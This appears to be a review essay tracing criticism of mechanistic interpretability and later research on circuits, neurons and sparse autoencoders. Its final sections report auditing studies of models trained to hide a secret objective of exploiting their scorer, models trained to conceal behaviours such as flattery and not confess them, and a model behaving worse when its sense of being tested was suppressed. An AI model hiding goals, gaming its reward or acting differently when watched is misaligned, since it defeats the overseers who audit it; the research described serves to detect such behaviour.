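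A commenter found the link to program synthesis plausible but far from obvious, and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another pointed out that mechanistic researchers already compared their work to reverse-engineering compiled software. Casper answered that they had drawn the analogy without getting any methods from it. A third wondered whether almost any science would count as program synthesis, since astronomers also look for rules that predict how things move. That is a fair worry, since astronomers succeeded without a general method for finding programs. The lack of one therefore doesn't show that networks are beyond explanation.

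In the most useful reply to EIS VI, about the word "automating", a reader considered full automation slightly too high a bar because human ideas are so useful. The reader's aim was for human labour to grow much more slowly than the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. Suppose a person needs one hour to explain a network of 1,000 neurons. A billion neurons would take a million hours if the work grows in proportion to size, but only three hours if it grows with the logarithm. Another reader still saw an advantage in full automation, because it would let researchers try out ideas faster.

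### What researchers have automated since

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits with a program called ACDC. The user supplies a task, example inputs and a measure of success. ACDC tries removing connections one by one and keeps those that make enough difference to that measure. A person still has to work out what the resulting subnetwork does. One of ACDC's authors saw it as a way to find a hypothesis for causal scrubbing to test. Casper had already warned that this kind of search may amount to compressing the network.

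Anthropic went further in March 2025 with circuit tracing, which its researchers describe in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Once they have found features, software computes which ones influenced one another and the answer on a particular prompt, and draws the result as a graph. People still have to interpret the features, group them and check the explanation by intervening on the model.

Anthropic's own summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The models of the time already reasoned in chains of thousands of words. If the effort grew in proportion to length, a text 100 times longer would take hundreds of hours. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations, have replicated and extended circuit tracing, so the method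 works outside the lab that invented it.

AI agents now write explanations as well. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had research agents at Goodfire experiment on neurons in an open language model and describe each one in plain language. Another model then used these descriptions in several tests:

- It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
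- It simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description rules out most random text. The other two are closer to what Casper wanted, since they use the explanation to predict or control something. But the agents describe one neuron at a time, and Casper asked for programs that explain how a complicated behaviour comes from many neurons working together.

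### Neurons that may not be mixed after all

In 2023, both sides assumed that many neurons respond to unrelated things. That October, Anthropic researchers wrote in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

Three years later, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and was by then at Goodfire, withdrew some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah had found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and *Zoom In* used the circuit to introduce superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published example. Casper's cherry-picking charge therefore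 applied to the example that introduced superposition, although Casper had accepted the phenomenon and objected to its name.

Cammarata attributes the image model's messy later layers to its architecture, and thinks weak interpretability tools made them look even worse. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. These versions didn't pack unrelated features together, although the superposition hypothesis would suggest they should.

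Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Some apparent mixtures of jobs developed gradually. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

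Other researchers have found related evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and built a complete circuit-tracing method on neurons alone. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the Arora of the 2016 paper.) In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

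Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, since the same neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Clean neurons wouldn't solve the scaling problem. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold as the models grew about a hundredfold, which is slower than proportional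 growth but much faster than logarithmic growth. Whether people can keep up will depend on how much of the interpreting AI agents can do for them.

If the new findings hold up, they weaken Anthropic's original reason for replacing neurons with learned features. They also weaken Casper's case for borrowing disentanglement methods, at least as a first step towards reading neurons. But he had also asked why safety researchers so rarely worked on making networks interpretable by design, and Cammarata's image model became readable through design changes, though other people had made them for different reasons.

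The older ideas may still apply elsewhere. The 2016 work on superposition was about word embeddings, and the neuron results don't contradict it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey said that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

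## Whether the methods have become useful

Casper's fourth charge was that years of work on circuits had not produced a tool engineers would choose over the alternatives. He complained in EIS VI that the field had contributed few new ways to diagnose, debug or edit models. He thought Wang and colleagues had come closest with their ablation tests on the Mary and John circuit.

He asks readers to imagine hearing tomorrow that safety researchers had studied circuits so carefully that they could now do the following:

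- Reverse-engineer an image-generating network so that people can control what it produces.
- Find and switch off the neurons behind a model's biases and its weakness to adversarial inputs.
- Name the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail.
- Debug a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting.
- Find hundreds of ways to fool an image classifier by pasting one picture into another.
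- Rediscover trojans that someone has planted in a network.

Casper asks readers how impressed they would be if circuits research produced a list of results that other researchers had already achieved by other methods. He thinks anyone who would be amazed is holding circuits work to a lower standard. The list compares one line of research with the best results from all the others, so it doesn't show how far behind circuits work was. A fairer comparison would test several methods on the same task, which is why he wanted benchmarks.

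### The replies of 2023

In his comments on Casper's opening post, Greenblatt gave another reason for the lack of tools, besides incomplete plans and rough hopes that the research will help. Some people do interpretability because it is interesting, prestigious, or their job. He wasn't very worried about this among people who say they are working on catastrophic risks. He thought rough hopes could lead people to spend resources badly, but he didn't think they made the research a bad bet overall. He also thought it plausible that too much effort was already going into interpretability.

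The most specific defence was Nanda's point that superposition was an obstacle to finding circuits in language models. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, made the stronger claim that in a model with more than one layer of neurons, superposition almost entirely prevents researchers from using their standard approach of treating each feature as a direction among the activations. Olah set out a similar plan in an essay that May, in which solving superposition would lay the foundation for later safety work, though he was explaining Anthropic's programme rather than answering Casper.

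This defence can be tested. If superposition was the main obstacle, a tool that separates the mixed features should make interpretability noticeably more useful. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to be that tool, and Anthropic published its first major results with them in October 2023.

### Redwood's doubts

Two months later, researchers at Redwood, one of the organisations Casper had criticised, made similar criticisms in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue in which Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris debated Nanda. The Redwood side said that current work seemed very far from useful and explained little of what happens inside models. Even after seeing the new results, they knew of no plausible account of how mechanistic interpretability would detect deception, but they still thought it a reasonable bet for some resources. Nanda agreed that the methods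 were not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, but he hesitated over "very far" because it is hard to predict how a young field will develop.

Nanda's optimism came partly from the structure people kept finding, such as induction heads and a neuron that fires on French text. The Redwood side replied that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour is well explained as induction. They estimated that a program doing strict induction would recover only 10–20% of the performance lost by removing such a head. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from copying some earlier words. His students' explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version accounted for only 30–40%.

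They also disagreed about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Researchers often measure this with the model's loss:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss using the explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Suppose a strong model has a loss of 2.0, an older model has 2.1, and a crude baseline that uses only word frequencies has 7.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the strong model's advantage over the baseline has a loss of 2.1. It might therefore explain only what the older model could already do, and miss the new abilities that people are worried about. The Redwood researchers' rough calculations for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave similar proportions, so they wanted explanations to recover about 99%.

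Nanda called this a compelling point and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that the bar was that high. But he thought the safety-relevant differences between two models might lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. The bar matters most for a full audit, and Nanda was already fairly pessimistic about "enumerative safety", the plan to list every feature in a model to rule out deception. A partial explanation might be enough for a narrower job. The Redwood side wanted more projects that attempted such a job and compared the result with other methods.

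### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper came out later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than the one used in the October work. This table simplifies his wording, which is preserved in full in the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

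| Prediction | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the features look meaningful | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down to change the model's behaviour | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| The model loses unwanted abilities while the autoencoder is running | 20% | No |
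| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| They find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| The autoencoder detects unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Researchers disturb its features to train a more robust model | 10% | No |
| They make arbitrary edits to the model, not just convenient ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

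The score is weak evidence of that. If the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically vary by about one in either direction, which is more than the shortfall of 0.74. The pattern of results is stronger evidence, since everything Anthropic did was the kind of demonstration that earlier papers had already contained, and nothing showed an advantage over another method. The market was on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to no, but eight was a high bar because it required five more successes.

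### The accusation of safety-washing

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that he was beginning to suspect Anthropic of safety-washing, or presenting its research as safety work to win favour with the public and governments. He objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to what he saw as a publicity routine around each release. He also pointed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

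Commenters thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo. One pointed out that Olah had just told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, and another said the venture capitalists were lying. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought Anthropic's confident statements had contributed to the misconception. Another commenter argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.

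Connor Leahy of Conjecture had already raised this suspicion in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, based on a 2023 talk. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but very early science, and thought it was currently more useful to companies like Anthropic for safety-washing than for reducing existential risk. Neither critic had direct evidence of Anthropic's motives. Casper's stronger complaint was that the company hadn't compared its edits with fine-tuning or other established ways to change a model's behaviour.

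### A more hopeful forecast

Later in 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation.
2. **Basic science.** They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. **Toy demonstrations.** They do a useful type of task, but in a simplified or hand-picked setting.
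4. **Useful engineering.** They do a useful task better than other machine learning methods can.
5. **Net safety benefit.** The tool also helps safety more than it helps people build more powerful AI.

Casper thought the field had barely entered the fourth tier and that nobody had reached the fifth. His example of the fourth was a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. A reader of EIS VI had already warned that mechanistic interpretability might speed up AI development, and Casper now wondered whether he should have worried less about the field failing and more about the consequences of its success.

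He was nevertheless more hopeful than before. He praised Sam Marks and colleagues, who had used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a small model without using labels that separated gender from the intended task. Nanda had started a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought surprisingly low. He also made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thought it had a 60% chance of fixing a known harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods, and gave each of the other seven predictions 20% or less.

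Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to tying the forecast to the next paper, saying his team would probably write up a single good result on its own or publish something else, such as negative results. He advised Casper to predict what would happen by a certain date instead. Casper replied that his probabilities added up to only 1.65 expected achievements, but promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing really well.

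### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In March 2025, Shah's team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned, much as Casper did, that if sparse autoencoders would eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. The team tested this on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

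The team compared a baseline linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features. They expected the restriction to help on new kinds of prompt, because a probe with fewer inputs is less able to learn accidental patterns. They trained both probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks.

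On the new prompts, the linear probe would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Sparse autoencoders helped the team check their data. One of the best features for identifying harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found similar problems in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They had also compared ordinary probes with autoencoder-based ones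 under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and incorrect labels, and the autoencoder-based probes rarely did better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they argue that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that researchers understand models better.

Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had overinvested in it. A commenter thought it unfair to test autoencoders against linear probes, because a probe learns a concept that people have defined, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which may be slightly different. The commenter suggested testing whether autoencoders help predict what the model will do.

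Mueller, Geiger and colleagues came closer to testing whether features match a model's own computation in *MIB* (2025). They used Geiger's method of swapping activations between runs to check whether researchers had found where a model stores something, such as the carried digit in an addition. The next table gives the average success rate of the swaps on grade-school science questions. The aim was to find where the model stores its answer or the answer's position in the list of choices.

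| Method | Gemma 2, answer | Gemma 2, position | Llama 3.1, answer | Llama 3.1, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (supervised) | 88% | 76% | 88% | 74% |
| Plain neurons | 82% | 63% | 85% | 69% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70% | 54% | 74% | 55% |

Autoencoder features did worse than the plain neurons they were meant to improve on. The winning method came from Geiger's own group, and it learns its directions by maximising the benchmark's score. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, since the experimenters selected both in the same way. In a separate contest to find circuits, the best methods did far better than random selection, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the field had made real progress. By Casper's standard, this is progress only relative to other interpretability methods, because no method from outside the field took part.

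Some researchers remain hopeful. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, calls sparse autoencoders the best attempt so far to separate a model's concepts, but admits that they hadn't helped at all in the author's own research. Marks argued that interpretability may be most valuable when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour, as in his gender bias experiment. But simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but not that it refuted his general argument.

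### Searching for hidden behaviour

Interpretability should be more useful for finding hidden behaviour, because an auditor doesn't know what to train a probe to detect. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. But the successful teams could also examine the training data, and Marks later said that searching text by meaning was a good baseline. The exercise therefore showed that sparse autoencoders could contribute to an audit, but not that they were necessary.

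*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly, with a different extra tool each time, and then submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals.

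Tools that read or changed those internals helped on some of the easier models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the sparse autoencoder tool worked from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could give the text-writing tool hints about what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little or couldn't separate its evidence from the noise.

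All these behaviours were artificial. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts when two of the program's variables were called "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such edits and asked an AI agent to predict which would change a model's behaviour. This is close to the test the commenter had wanted from Google DeepMind.

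The agent could read the conversation and, in some versions, use sparse autoencoders or one of two newer tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it still held after another AI spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them.

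This is a strong negative result for tools that only read activations. It is weaker evidence about circuits research, which depends on changing activations to see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because they could have come too close to running the experiment whose outcome the agent had to predict.

### Use without full understanding

By mid-2025, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and thought sparse autoencoders were overrated. That December, his team at Google DeepMind announced a turn to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers would start from a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks. This is very close to what Casper had asked for in 2023. Under this approach, a good result may come from a linear probe or a well-chosen prompt, which would be a success for safety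 but not for the original programme of reverse-engineering models.

Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders in its safety assessments of new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. According to a later update in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation, but the update still calls the ordinary method "unwieldy".

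The use of a tool in an assessment shows that its developers find it helpful, but not that it works better than another method. The case for such a tool may be strongest when a question is hard to settle just by talking to the model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, and the model sometimes behaved worse. An auditor who relies on prompts has to make a test realistic enough that the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, which becomes harder as models improve.
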